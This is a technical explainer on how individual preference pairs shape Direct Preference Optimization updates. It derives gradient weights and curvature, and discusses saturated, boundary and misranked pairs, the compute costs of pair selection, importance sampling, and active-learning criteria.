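# Selecting Preference Pairs During Direct Preference Optimization: Wasted Gradients, Curricula and Stability Scores

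## What does one preference pair contribute to a DPO update?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on records of which of two answers a person, or another model acting as judge, preferred. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has been trained further on example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. By then the model can answer questions, and DPO changes which of its possible answers it tends to give. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model on such comparisons and then train the language model to earn high scores from it.

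Preference datasets range from a few thousand comparisons to the 170,000 dialogues in the Anthropic collection that Rafailov and colleagues used, and ordinary DPO uses every comparison equally often. Several research groups have since argued that training should select among them, because some comparisons teach the model almost nothing at a given point in training and others may push it in unreliable directions. To judge this argument, we need to know how a single comparison changes the model, which we can derive from DPO's loss function with a little calculus.

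### The pair, the two models and the margin

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser). In a mathematics dataset, the chosen response might be a correct solution and the rejected response a solution with an error.

DPO trains a model called the policy, π_θ, by changing its parameters θ, and measures those changes against a frozen copy called the reference model, π_ref. Each model assigns a response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). This product is tiny for a response of several hundred tokens, so the formulas use its logarithm.

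From these two probabilities DPO computes an implicit reward for a response y:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The constant β scales the reward. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task.

The formula comes from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. For any reward r, the optimal policy is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Solving this expression for the reward gives the log-ratio above plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so this term cancels in the comparison, and DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

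The difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin:

m = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons to turn the margin m, the difference in reward, into a probability by taking its sigmoid: p = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). This p is the policy's confidence in the recorded preference. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 4 and lowered the rejected response's by 6. The implicit rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, so the margin is 1 and p is about 0.73.

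The margin is a sum over tokens, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes explicit, so it builds up with length. With β at 0.1, a margin of 3 requires a total shift of 30 in log-probability. Two 300-token responses can reach this total with an average shift of only 0.05 per token, upward in the chosen response and downward in the rejected one.

### From the loss to the gradient

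For one pair, the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence:

L = −log σ(m) = −log p

It is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 1. To see how a pair changes the policy, one differentiates the loss, first with respect to the margin. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and dividing by σ(m), as the logarithm requires, leaves

dL/dm = −(1 − p)

The margin in turn depends on the parameters only through the policy, since the reference model's probabilities are constants. Its gradient is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. By the chain rule,

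∇L = −β (1 − p) [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

Gradient descent moves the parameters against this gradient, so each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor β(1 − p) scales both pushes, and 1 − p is the pair's gradient weight.

β is the same for every pair, so it does not by itself make one pair count for more than another. It does two jobs at once, however, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out. It multiplies every update, much as a learning rate does, and it also sits inside the margin, where it determines how quickly a given change in the policy uses up the gradient weight.

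The expression in square brackets is a vector that gives the direction of the push. It has one entry for each of the model's parameters and differs from pair to pair. Where the two responses begin with the same tokens, the gradients for those tokens are identical and cancel. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured these difference vectors in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters and found that more than 90% of their entries were close to zero.

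The content of the rejected response determines how much useful contrast remains. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. A rejected program that returns the smallest number contrasts with the chosen one on the point that matters. One that returns the largest number but never less than zero differs from the chosen program only in its faulty lower limit. In their experiments on code generation, they kept the prompts and chosen responses fixed and changed only the source of the rejected responses. For a student model with 14 billion parameters, the average success rate rose from 59.73% to 63.28% when they replaced rejected responses from a model of the student's size with ones from a 1-billion-parameter model. All of these pairs had the same gradient weight at the start of training, so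 the weight alone doesn't fully measure a pair's value.

"Up" and "down" describe the direction in which one pair pushes at one step. Over a whole run, the probabilities can move differently, because all pairs act on the same parameters and the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports runs of a small model, Pythia-410M, in which the chosen and the rejected response both became less probable while the separation between them improved. The margin grows as long as the rejected response falls faster, so a large margin does not show that the policy has become more likely to produce the chosen response. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch (one pass through the data) kept losing it in each of the next three.

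### How the weight changes with the margin

The table gives the gradient weight at six margins.

| Margin m | Confidence p | Gradient weight 1 − p | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | Relative to the reference model, the policy has moved strongly towards the rejected response. The pair pushes with nearly the greatest possible weight. |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | The policy leans towards the rejected response. The weight is about one and a half times its starting value. |
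| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The policy has not moved towards either response. Every pair starts here. |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | The policy leans towards the chosen response, and a little over half of the starting weight remains. |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | The policy has moved strongly towards the chosen response. Less than a tenth of the starting weight remains. |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | The pair has almost no effect. About 75 such pairs carry as much weight as one pair with a margin of zero. |

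DPO's own weighting reduces the influence of pairs the policy has learned much more than it increases the influence of pairs the policy gets wrong. However badly the policy gets a pair wrong, the pair's weight cannot exceed 1, which is twice its starting value. But the weight can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Once a pair is well separated, each further unit of margin divides its weight by almost e, or about 2.7.

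### Every pair starts with the same weight

In the standard setup, the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model. The ratio inside every implicit reward is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so every margin is 0, every p is 0.5 and every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. A pair with an obviously bad rejected response therefore has the same weight as a pair with a subtly bad one, though their gradients point in different directions.

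If all margins are zero, the size of the first gradient must be exactly proportional to β. Kruzhilov tested this consequence on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over a twentyfold range of β, the measured size divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%.

Pairs get different weights only as training moves their margins apart, which takes a while in ordinary runs. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, tracked p(1 − p), the curvature of the loss, which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks as p moves toward 0 or 1. Its mean under standard DPO was 0.24993 over the first 83 steps and 0.23724 afterwards. If every pair had the same margin, those values would correspond to margins of about 0.03 and 0.5. The averages don't show the spread between pairs, but they suggest that the typical pair in that run never came near the bottom rows of the table.

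Other runs reach much larger margins. *ACPO* (2026) reports that standard DPO on a model for images and text ended with an implicit reward of roughly +2 for chosen responses and −25 for rejected ones. At the resulting margin of 27, the gradient weight is about two parts in a trillion.

Sasaki and Sato added up the weight each pair received during training and found that the pairs' contributions became more unequal over time. When they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 1,000 pairs, the most heavily weighted tenth of the pairs held about 11% of the total weight at first and 40 to 44% after 1,000 epochs. An even split would have given them 10%. Nobody trains for 1,000 epochs in practice, but Sasaki and Sato also found the weight concentrating on a small subset of pairs within three epochs of full fine-tuning on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

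### What uniform sampling means

Uniform sampling means that the training program draws each pair equally often. It typically shuffles the dataset, splits it into batches and goes through all of them before repeating any pair. The loss for a batch is the unweighted average of its pairs' losses, and the policy learns from the entire batch, an approach that Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) describe and propose to change in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*.

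In *Not All Preferences Are Created Equal*, the paper that introduced the selection method SAGE, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that DPO typically treats all preference pairs uniformly. This is true of how pairs are drawn and averaged, but not of the gradient, where a pair's weight depends on its margin. If one pair in a batch has a margin of 0 and another a margin of 5, the first has about 75 times the weight of the second.

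Rafailov and colleagues regarded this unequal weighting as essential. They compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which also raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but lacks the factor 1 − p. On summarization prompts, the model trained this way mostly repeated a single word, which they attributed to lowering probabilities without limit.

DPO already weights each pair's gradient in proportion to 1 − p, and a selection method multiplies that weight by 1 if it keeps the pair or by 0 if it drops it. The program can also skip the compute-intensive part of a training step for a dropped pair, which a small gradient weight alone does not allow.

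### Saturated, boundary and misranked pairs

Three terms describe which range a pair's margin falls in at a given moment. The ranges have no sharp boundaries, and a pair can move from one to another as the policy changes.

A saturated pair has a large positive margin and a gradient weight close to zero, as in the rows for 3 and 5. Wu and colleagues call pairs with negligible gradients "thin-margin" pairs, which is confusing because under the DPO formula those pairs have large margins.

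A boundary pair has a margin near zero, so p is near 0.5 and a small change in the policy can flip the predicted preference. At the first step of a standard run, every pair is a boundary pair.

A misranked pair has a negative margin, and if the margin is strongly negative, the pair is a confident error. The error may be in the label rather than the policy. If an annotator marked the wrong response as chosen, a policy that has learned the better answer from other pairs will have a negative margin on this pair, and the formula will still give the mistaken label a high weight.

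A pair being misranked in this sense is different from the policy giving the rejected response a higher probability, a distinction Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) draw in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. The margin measures change since the start of training, and the reference model may have started with the two responses in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and training has brought these to −112 and −104. With β at 0.1, the margin is 1.2 and the gradient weight has already fallen to 0.23, but the policy still gives the rejected response about 3,000 times the probability of the chosen one.

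Such cases are common. Chen and colleagues found that widely used preference-trained models gave the chosen response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs on most datasets tested, and that DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Length explains some of these errors, because chosen responses tend to be longer and every additional token lowers a response's probability. Zephyr-7B, a DPO-trained model, ranked 42% of pairs correctly by raw probability and 54% after an adjustment for length, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

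## Does training on every pair waste computation?

A saturated pair takes as long to process as any other pair of the same length. The training program runs both responses through the policy, computes the loss and backpropagates it through the layers, whether the pair's gradient weight is 0.5 or 0.0005. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, a revision of their SAGE paper, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this uniform treatment "wasteful and potentially harmful". Before DPO existed, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) argued in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* that most of the computation in neural network training goes to examples the network already handles properly.

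For DPO, the possible saving depends on how many pairs are saturated and how much it costs to find them.

### When pairs become saturated

Every margin is zero at the first step, so no pair starts out saturated. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trains in several iterations and uses the starting checkpoint of each as the reference model, so every margin returns to zero when a new iteration begins.

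How soon a pair becomes saturated depends partly on the length of its responses. When β is 0.1, a margin of 3 requires a log-probability shift of 30. The table shows the shift per token when this total is divided evenly over two responses of equal length.

| Tokens in each response | Average shift per token | Effect on a token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | About doubles in the chosen response and halves in the rejected one |
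| 300 | 0.05 | Changes by about 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | Changes by about 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0015 | Changes by about 0.15% |

A barely noticeable change is therefore enough to saturate a long mathematical solution, but a short answer needs a drastic one. Wu and colleagues train on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, so saturation could come early in their setting.

The figures in the table apply only if every shift increases the margin. If the shifts were random, most would cancel, and the total would grow only with the square root of the length. Two 10,000-token responses would then need a typical shift of about 0.2 per token to reach a margin of 3, over a hundred times the figure in the table. Length speeds up saturation mainly when the chosen and rejected responses differ consistently, for example in a phrase or format that recurs throughout.

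In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported margins from DPO runs on translation. For each source sentence, they sampled 32 translations from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with an automatic quality metric and paired the best with the worst. They trained on about 16,000 of these clear pairs with β at 0.1, then measured margins on pairs built the same way from a different test set. The average margin was 8.2. A pair with that margin has a gradient weight below 0.0003.

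The standard deviation was 12.0, however, so the pairs varied widely around the average, and some were misranked. One of their rules for telling clear preferences from ties in effect checks whether the margin is above about 1.4 or below about −1.4. Of the clear pairs, 84% passed, so most of them had a gradient weight either below 0.2 or above 0.8.

A larger β did not prevent saturation in these runs. The policy moved less at β = 1.0, with a log-probability shift of 10 compared with 82 at β = 0.1, but the average margin still reached 10.0, which left the pairs with almost no weight.

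Saturation depended on which pairs were in the data. Chen, Yang and colleagues also built tied pairs from the two translations closest in quality. When ties made up half of the training data, the average margin on clear pairs fell to 2.4 at β = 0.1. In a run with β at 0.7, the gradient weights stayed high with the mixed data, whereas with clear pairs alone they levelled off after about 500 batches. The mixed dataset produced worse translations, even though the waste argument implies that it made better use of computation. A high gradient weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a pair is worth training on.

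Other runs show little saturation. Qu and colleagues measured a curvature that corresponds to a typical margin of only about 0.5, so a method that drops saturated pairs would have dropped few there. Saturation seems most likely in long runs on clear preferences. Datasets with clear preferences are common, since developers often discard pairs with similar responses before training, as the Llama 3 team did.

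### What it costs to find the saturated pairs

To see when selection can save computation, suppose the forward pass, which computes the probabilities of both responses, takes 1 unit of computation per pair. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about 2 units, a ratio that Katharopoulos and Fleuret also assume. Ordinary training then takes about 3 units per pair.

A selection method that uses current margins must run a forward pass on every candidate before it can drop any. If it then trains on a fraction γ of the candidates from scratch, the cost per candidate is

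1 + 3γ

This equals 3 when γ is 2/3, so a method with separate scoring must drop more than a third of the pairs to save computation.

If the program can reuse the forward pass, the computation falls to 1 + 2γ, so dropping even a few pairs saves some. To reuse it, the program must score and train with the same parameters and keep the intermediate results in memory until it has chosen the pairs. This is practical within a single batch but much harder for a pool that feeds many training steps, because the policy changes after the first step.

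| Share kept (γ) | Cost with separate scoring | Cost with a reused forward pass | Cost of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 67% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Scoring a candidate pair takes 1 unit of computation and training on it takes 3, so even a method that discards almost every pair cannot process the dataset more than three times as fast as training on every pair.

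SAGE keeps all the pairs in its pool at the start of training and 40% at the end. If the share falls steadily, it averages 70%, and the model gives 3.1 units of computation, slightly more than ordinary training. This is consistent with what Wu and colleagues report, that wall-clock time stayed comparable. Keeping 40% throughout would take 2.2 units, 27% less than ordinary training.

This estimate leaves out some details that move the break-even point. DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities, but developers can compute these once and store them because the reference model never changes. When sequences are long, the program often has to discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass for every pair it trains on. Ordinary training then takes 4 units of computation and selection takes 1 + 4γ, so the break-even point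 rises to 3/4.

Scoring the pairs with a smaller model also reduces computation. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, train a small model on a random sample of the pairs and use its implicit rewards to score the whole dataset. They found that the margins from a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model correlated strongly. If scoring takes a third of a unit of computation, selection breaks even at a γ of about 0.89, not counting the computation used to train the small model. But these scores stay fixed while the policy changes, so they cannot show which pairs the policy has since learned.

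The compute used for scoring also matters for comparisons with random sampling. A size-matched random subset of 40% takes only 1.2 units of compute per pair in the dataset, because it needs no scores. Selection takes 2.2 units, and a developer could use the same compute to train on a random 73% of the pairs. The size-matched control tests whether the selected pairs are better than average, but a test of efficiency should give random sampling as much compute as selection.

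### What near-zero gradients do to a batch

Saturated pairs also take up places in a batch. Suppose that 12 of the 16 pairs in a batch are saturated and the other 4 have sizeable gradients. The average gradient over all 16 pairs is about a quarter of the average over those 4, so with plain gradient descent the step is about a quarter as long.

Most language-model training uses the optimizer Adam or a close variant, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and scales the step by the first divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size, the numerator and denominator do too, so the step stays the same size.

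This cancellation is only partial. With common settings, the average of squared gradients reaches back about a thousand steps. If gradients shrink over fewer steps than that, the denominator still reflects the larger earlier gradients, and the updates become smaller. Adam also adds a small constant to the denominator, which begins to matter when gradients are tiny.

Adam cannot reduce the noise that comes from having only 4 active pairs. If the pairs' gradients vary independently around a common direction, the random error relative to the signal is twice as large with 4 pairs as with 16. So with Adam, filling the batch with active pairs mainly makes the step more reliable, and may not make it much longer.

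### Sampling pairs by gradient size

Importance sampling, an established way to reduce this noise, draws some examples more often than others and corrects for the uneven sampling. Zhao and Zhang (2014), in *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling*, derived the best sampling probabilities for a single step.

Suppose a dataset has N pairs with gradients g₁ to g_N, and the program draws pair i with probability q_i. Before the update, it multiplies the gradient of the pair by 1/(N q_i). The expected gradient is then

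Σ q_i · g_i / (N q_i) = (1/N) Σ g_i

This equals the average gradient over the whole dataset, the same as under uniform sampling. The equality holds for any probabilities that give every pair with a nonzero gradient some chance of being drawn. A pair drawn twice as often gets half the weight each time, so its total influence doesn't change.

The probabilities do affect the variance, which is smallest when each q_i is proportional to the length, or norm, of g_i. Every corrected gradient the program could draw then has the same length, and only the directions vary. The gain is large if a few pairs have much longer gradients than the rest, and zero if all have the same length.

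Using these probabilities requires the gradient of every example at every step, which is the computation that selection is supposed to avoid. Zhao and Zhang call this "clearly inefficient" and use fixed upper bounds on the gradient norms instead. Katharopoulos and Fleuret derived an upper bound from the last layer of the network, and computing it takes only a forward pass. Their method draws a large batch at random, scores it, resamples a smaller batch in proportion to the scores and reweights the examples.

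They also calculated when this sampling saves computation. In one experiment, they scored 48 images at one unit of computation each and trained on 16 of them at three units each, for a total of 96 units. Ordinary training on 16 images takes 48 units, so the sampling had to reduce the variance by at least as much as doubling the batch size would. Their program estimates this reduction during training and samples uniformly until the reduction is large enough.

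In that experiment, they fine-tuned an image classifier to recognize 67 kinds of indoor scene. After half an hour, importance sampling reached a test error of 28.06%, compared with 33.74% for uniform sampling. Sampling in proportion to the loss worked less well in their experiments. It increased variance early in training on one image dataset and slowed convergence on a task with handwritten digits.

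These results come from classifiers, and DPO would need a different score. The norm of a pair's DPO gradient is 1 − p times the norm of the margin's gradient. The forward pass gives 1 − p with almost no extra computation, but the norm of the margin's gradient requires a backward pass or an approximation. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) describes an approximation for ordinary networks, based on the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs.

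Katharopoulos and Fleuret note that gradient norms are nearly equal in the first iterations, so scoring examples at that stage takes time but still results in nearly uniform sampling. In DPO, the gradient weights are exactly equal at the first step, so any differences in norm at that step must come from the margin's gradient.

### Dropping pairs changes the objective

Most selection methods for DPO, including SAGE, rank the pairs and drop those at the bottom. A dropped pair has zero probability of being sampled in that round, so reweighting the remaining pairs cannot restore its contribution. Training then optimizes a different objective, which may have a different solution.

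An example with three pairs shows how much this can matter. Three annotators compare the same two answers, A and B. Two prefer A and one prefers B, which gives three preference pairs. Let p be the policy's confidence that A is better. The two pairs that favour A each have a gradient weight of 1 − p, and the pair that favours B has a weight of p. If the program trains on all three equally, the pushes balance when

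2(1 − p) = p

The solution is p = 2/3, which matches the share of annotators who prefer A. Other ways of choosing pairs lead to other values of p.

| How the program chooses pairs | Where p settles |
|---|---|
| All three pairs equally | 0.67 |
| In proportion to gradient norm, with reweighting | 0.67 |
| In proportion to gradient norm, without reweighting | 0.59 |
| Only a pair with the largest gradient weight | 0.50 |
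| Only the two pairs that favour A | Approaches 1 |

Without reweighting, a pair's gradient size affects both how often the program draws the pair and how much the pair changes the model. The balance condition is then 2(1 − p)² = p², which gives p ≈ 0.59.

If the program trains only on a pair with the largest weight, it picks the pair that favours B whenever p is above 0.5, which lowers p, and a pair that favours A whenever p is below 0.5, which raises p. The policy ends up favouring neither answer, although two of the three annotators preferred A. This rule minimizes the largest of the three losses instead of their average. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) presents a softer version of that objective as a way to improve how well a network generalizes.

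The two pairs that favour A have the smaller weights when p is 2/3, but p would not stay at 2/3 without them. Saturated pairs in a large dataset can also matter despite their small weights. If 95 of every 100 pairs have a margin of 5 and the other 5 have a margin of 0, the saturated pairs together supply about a fifth of the total gradient weight. A method that drops them loses that fifth, though it can partly make up for this by rescoring pairs later and bringing back those whose margins have fallen.

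Deng and colleagues choose pairs with large margins, as in the last row of the table, and argue that the bias this adds to the objective is useful. In their analysis, errors in the recorded preferences shrink a model's learned parameters toward zero, and selecting pairs with large margins offsets the shrinkage by inflating the parameters. They warn that training then needs regularization or early stopping, because a model that can separate all the selected pairs can keep lowering its loss by making its parameters larger.

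Whether the bias helps depends on why the third annotator chose B. If it was a mistake, dropping that pair removes it, and p should be close to 1. If people really disagree about the two answers, p should stay near 2/3, and dropping the pair makes the policy overconfident. The three recorded preferences are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

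## Why would pairs near the decision boundary give noisy updates?

Saturated pairs waste computation, but Wu and colleagues regard boundary pairs as the more serious problem. They argue that the loss has high curvature where p is near 0.5, so a small change in the policy can produce large, erratic gradients that disrupt the training of long chains of reasoning. Researchers who study which comparisons to send to human annotators start from the same formula but conclude that boundary pairs are the most valuable.

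### Curvature in the margin

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. The slope with respect to the margin is −(1 − p), and p rises at the rate p(1 − p) as the margin grows, so

d²L/dm² = p(1 − p)

The loss curve is nearly flat for saturated pairs and steep but nearly straight for confident errors. Boundary pairs fall between the two, where the curvature peaks at 0.25.

Gradient descent sets the length of each step from the slope at the current point, so it can overshoot where the slope changes quickly. On a bowl-shaped loss with constant curvature h, the slope at distance d from the bottom is hd, so a step size of η moves the point by ηhd. If ηh is 1, the step lands on the bottom. If ηh is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots but still ends closer to the bottom than it began, and if ηh is above 2, every step ends farther away.

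The loss on a single preference pair has no minimum to overshoot, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Overshooting in the margin requires pairs with conflicting labels, such as those from the three annotators, two of whom prefer A. Suppose the program adjusts the margin directly to reduce the average loss of the three pairs. That loss is lowest at a margin of 0.69, where p is 2/3 and the curvature is 0.22, so step sizes above 9 are unstable. Starting from zero with a step size of 4, the margin goes to 0.67 and then 0.69. With a step size of 12, it goes to 2.0, −0.6, 3.1 and −0.4, and continues to oscillate.

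The formula also limits how much a boundary pair's gradient weight can vary. Changing the margin by 0.1 changes the weight by at most 0.025, for instance from 0.5 to 0.475. A very large gradient must therefore come from a large ∇m (the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters), which p(1 − p) doesn't measure.

### Curvature in the parameters

Training changes the model's parameters, and the margin moves as a result. Differentiating ∇L = −(1 − p)∇m once more with the product rule gives

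∇²L = p(1 − p) ∇m∇mᵀ − (1 − p) ∇²m

This matrix, the Hessian, has a row and a column for every parameter and describes how the slope in one parameter changes as another moves. The matrix ∇m∇mᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in the margin's gradient, and ∇²m describes how the margin curves. Qu and colleagues write out the same two terms. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) also derives them, and connects a Hessian near zero with a flat loss landscape where optimization may stall.

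| Margin m | Weight on ∇m∇mᵀ | Weight on ∇²m | Ratio of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.953 | 21 |
| −1 | 0.197 | 0.731 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.269 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 1.05 |

For saturated pairs, both weights approach zero. For confident errors, the weight on ∇m∇mᵀ approaches zero while the weight on ∇²m approaches its maximum of 1. The loss on a confident error can therefore have low curvature with respect to the margin but high curvature with respect to the parameters, if the margin itself curves sharply as the parameters change. The ∇²m term can be positive or negative, so it may also cancel some of the curvature.

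β also matters here. Because the margin contains β as a factor, ∇m∇mᵀ scales with β² and ∇²m with β. At a given p, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 shrinks ∇m∇mᵀ a hundredfold but ∇²m only tenfold, so the margin's curvature matters relatively more at the β of 0.1 that Wu and colleagues use.

Theoretical work often removes the ∇²m term by assuming a log-linear policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the gradient of the margin then doesn't depend on the parameters, so ∇²m is zero. Training only the last layer of a network roughly fits this assumption. For neural policies in general, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes only that the second derivative has an upper bound.

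Even where ∇²m is zero, a pair's curvature depends on the length of ∇m as well as on p. For example, if a pair at a margin of 2 has a ∇m twice as long as a boundary pair's, its curvature is 0.105 × 4, or 0.42, in units of the boundary pair's squared ∇m length. The boundary pair's curvature is only 0.25 in the same units.

In the DPO run where Qu and colleagues saw the mean of p(1 − p) fall slightly, the mean gradient norm rose from about 30 to 90. Gradient weights can at most double, so they cannot explain a tripling. The margin gradients must have grown longer, or the gradients within a batch must have cancelled each other less.

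The paper's own method, LSC-DPO, adjusts β during training to hold the average margin near a target. It kept margin curvature higher than ordinary DPO did (0.244 against 0.237), yet its mean gradient norm was lower, at 73. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it also had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges answers (22.7% against 19.2%). Staying close to the boundary evidently didn't destabilize this run. But a lower β shrinks every gradient directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

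### Three meanings of noise

"Noise" can mean that the policy is uncertain about a pair (p is near 0.5), that annotators disagree about which of the two answers to choose, or that optimization is unstable, with steps overshooting or gradients jumping in size from one batch to the next.

A short calculation separates uncertainty from disagreement. Let q be the share of annotators who prefer answer A, and p the policy's confidence that A is better. If a randomly chosen annotator picks A, the pair pushes the margin in A's favour with weight 1 − p, and otherwise it pushes against A with weight p. The average push is q − p. The two possible pushes always differ by exactly 1, so their variance is

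q(1 − q)

The policy's confidence doesn't appear in this expression, so disagreement makes the push vary by the same amount whether the policy is undecided or certain. The variance equals p(1 − p) only when the policy's confidence matches the annotators' split, and at the first step of training p is 0.5 for every pair regardless of q.

| Example | Policy uncertain | Annotators disagree | Optimization unstable |
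|---|---|---|---|
| A correct and an incorrect sum, at the first step | Yes | No | No, if steps are short |
| Two good poems, after the policy has memorized the recorded choice | No | Yes | No, if steps are short |
| A correct proof that the policy has moved strongly against, with a very long ∇m | No | No | Possibly |

Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They discarded pairs whose final answers were identical, and kept newly generated rejected responses only if the final answer was wrong. Annotators would rarely disagree about such pairs, so the argument against boundary pairs in this setting has to be that they make optimization unstable.

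*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of an annotator's choice as the product of the annotator's attention and the difference in reward. An even split can therefore come from attentive people comparing two equally good answers, or from inattentive people comparing a good answer with a bad one. Unless we know how attentive they were, we can estimate only the product from the labels. The information each label carries about the reward difference scales with the square of attention, so a near-random label from an inattentive annotator carries almost none.

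### Measured curvature and gradient spikes

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-norm traces cannot show that boundary pairs cause instability, because the gradient with respect to the margin is largest as p approaches 0, while the curvature is largest at p = 0.5. In their revised paper, they therefore measured the curvature of individual pairs at steps 50, 150 and 250 of a run of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The run used a related loss, noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), which computes a separate p for each response but has a Hessian with the same two kinds of term as DPO's.

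The Hessian of a model with 1.5 billion parameters has more than 2 × 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. A Hessian-vector product avoids building it. The program computes a pair's gradient, takes its dot product with a fixed direction u, and differentiates the result, which yields Hu. Wu and colleagues chose u as the pair's own gradient scaled to length 1 and calculated

κ = uᵀHu

This is the pair's curvature along the line in which it pushes the parameters, and it includes the contribution of ∇²m.

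They measured κ only for pairs in the candidate pool active at the time. They compared the pairs that SAGE retained with a high-curvature group, the quarter of the pool with the largest κ. They counted a training step as a spike if its gradient norm exceeded twice the running median over a window of 20 steps. High-curvature pairs coincided with spikes in 21% of the steps they took part in, compared with 5% for retained pairs.

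The fourfold gap is evidence that high curvature and gradient spikes occur together. It is weaker evidence about which pairs cause the spikes, because the count attributes each spike to all 16 pairs in the batch. If batches were drawn at random, 99% would contain at least one pair from the top quarter, so one such pair could not be enough to cause a spike. The two groups would also mostly share batches, so their percentages would be close. The gap of 21% to 5% therefore suggests that the groups often trained in different batches, which may have differed in other ways.

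The two groups also come from different rules. The top quarter is chosen by κ, while SAGE retains pairs by a score computed from p and response length, so the retained pairs may differ from the rest in length as well as curvature. The bottom quarter by κ would be a natural counterpart to the top quarter. The groups can also overlap. Early in training, when SAGE still keeps more than three quarters of a pool, the retained pairs must include some of the top quarter.

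It is also unclear how κ relates to p. If ∇²m is negligible, then for the DPO loss κ equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of ∇m, while the pair's gradient norm equals (1 − p) times that length. A long ∇m raises both, so high-curvature pairs would tend to have large gradients even if every pair had the same p. Justifying dropping pairs because p is near 0.5 would require evidence that the pairs with the largest κ are mostly boundary pairs, and the two percentages don't establish that.

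### Why active learning favours boundary pairs

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. A common guide is the Fisher information, which measures how much a label that nobody has seen yet would, on average, narrow down the model's parameters. It is the expected square of the log-likelihood's gradient. If the policy's confidence p is correct, the label for a pair multiplies ∇m by 1 − p with probability p, and by −p with probability 1 − p. The expected square is

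p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The Fisher information of the pair is therefore p(1 − p)∇m∇mᵀ, which is also the part of the Hessian that peaks at the boundary. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so about five labels at p = 0.95 provide as much information as one label at the boundary, given the same ∇m.

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, build a selection method on this result. They assume a log-linear policy, for which the Hessian of the DPO loss and the Fisher information are the same matrix:

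β² Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ

Here φ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. Their method uses D-optimal design, which selects the pairs that maximize the determinant of this matrix. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a larger determinant means a smaller confidence region around the estimated parameters. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the same criterion to training reward models.

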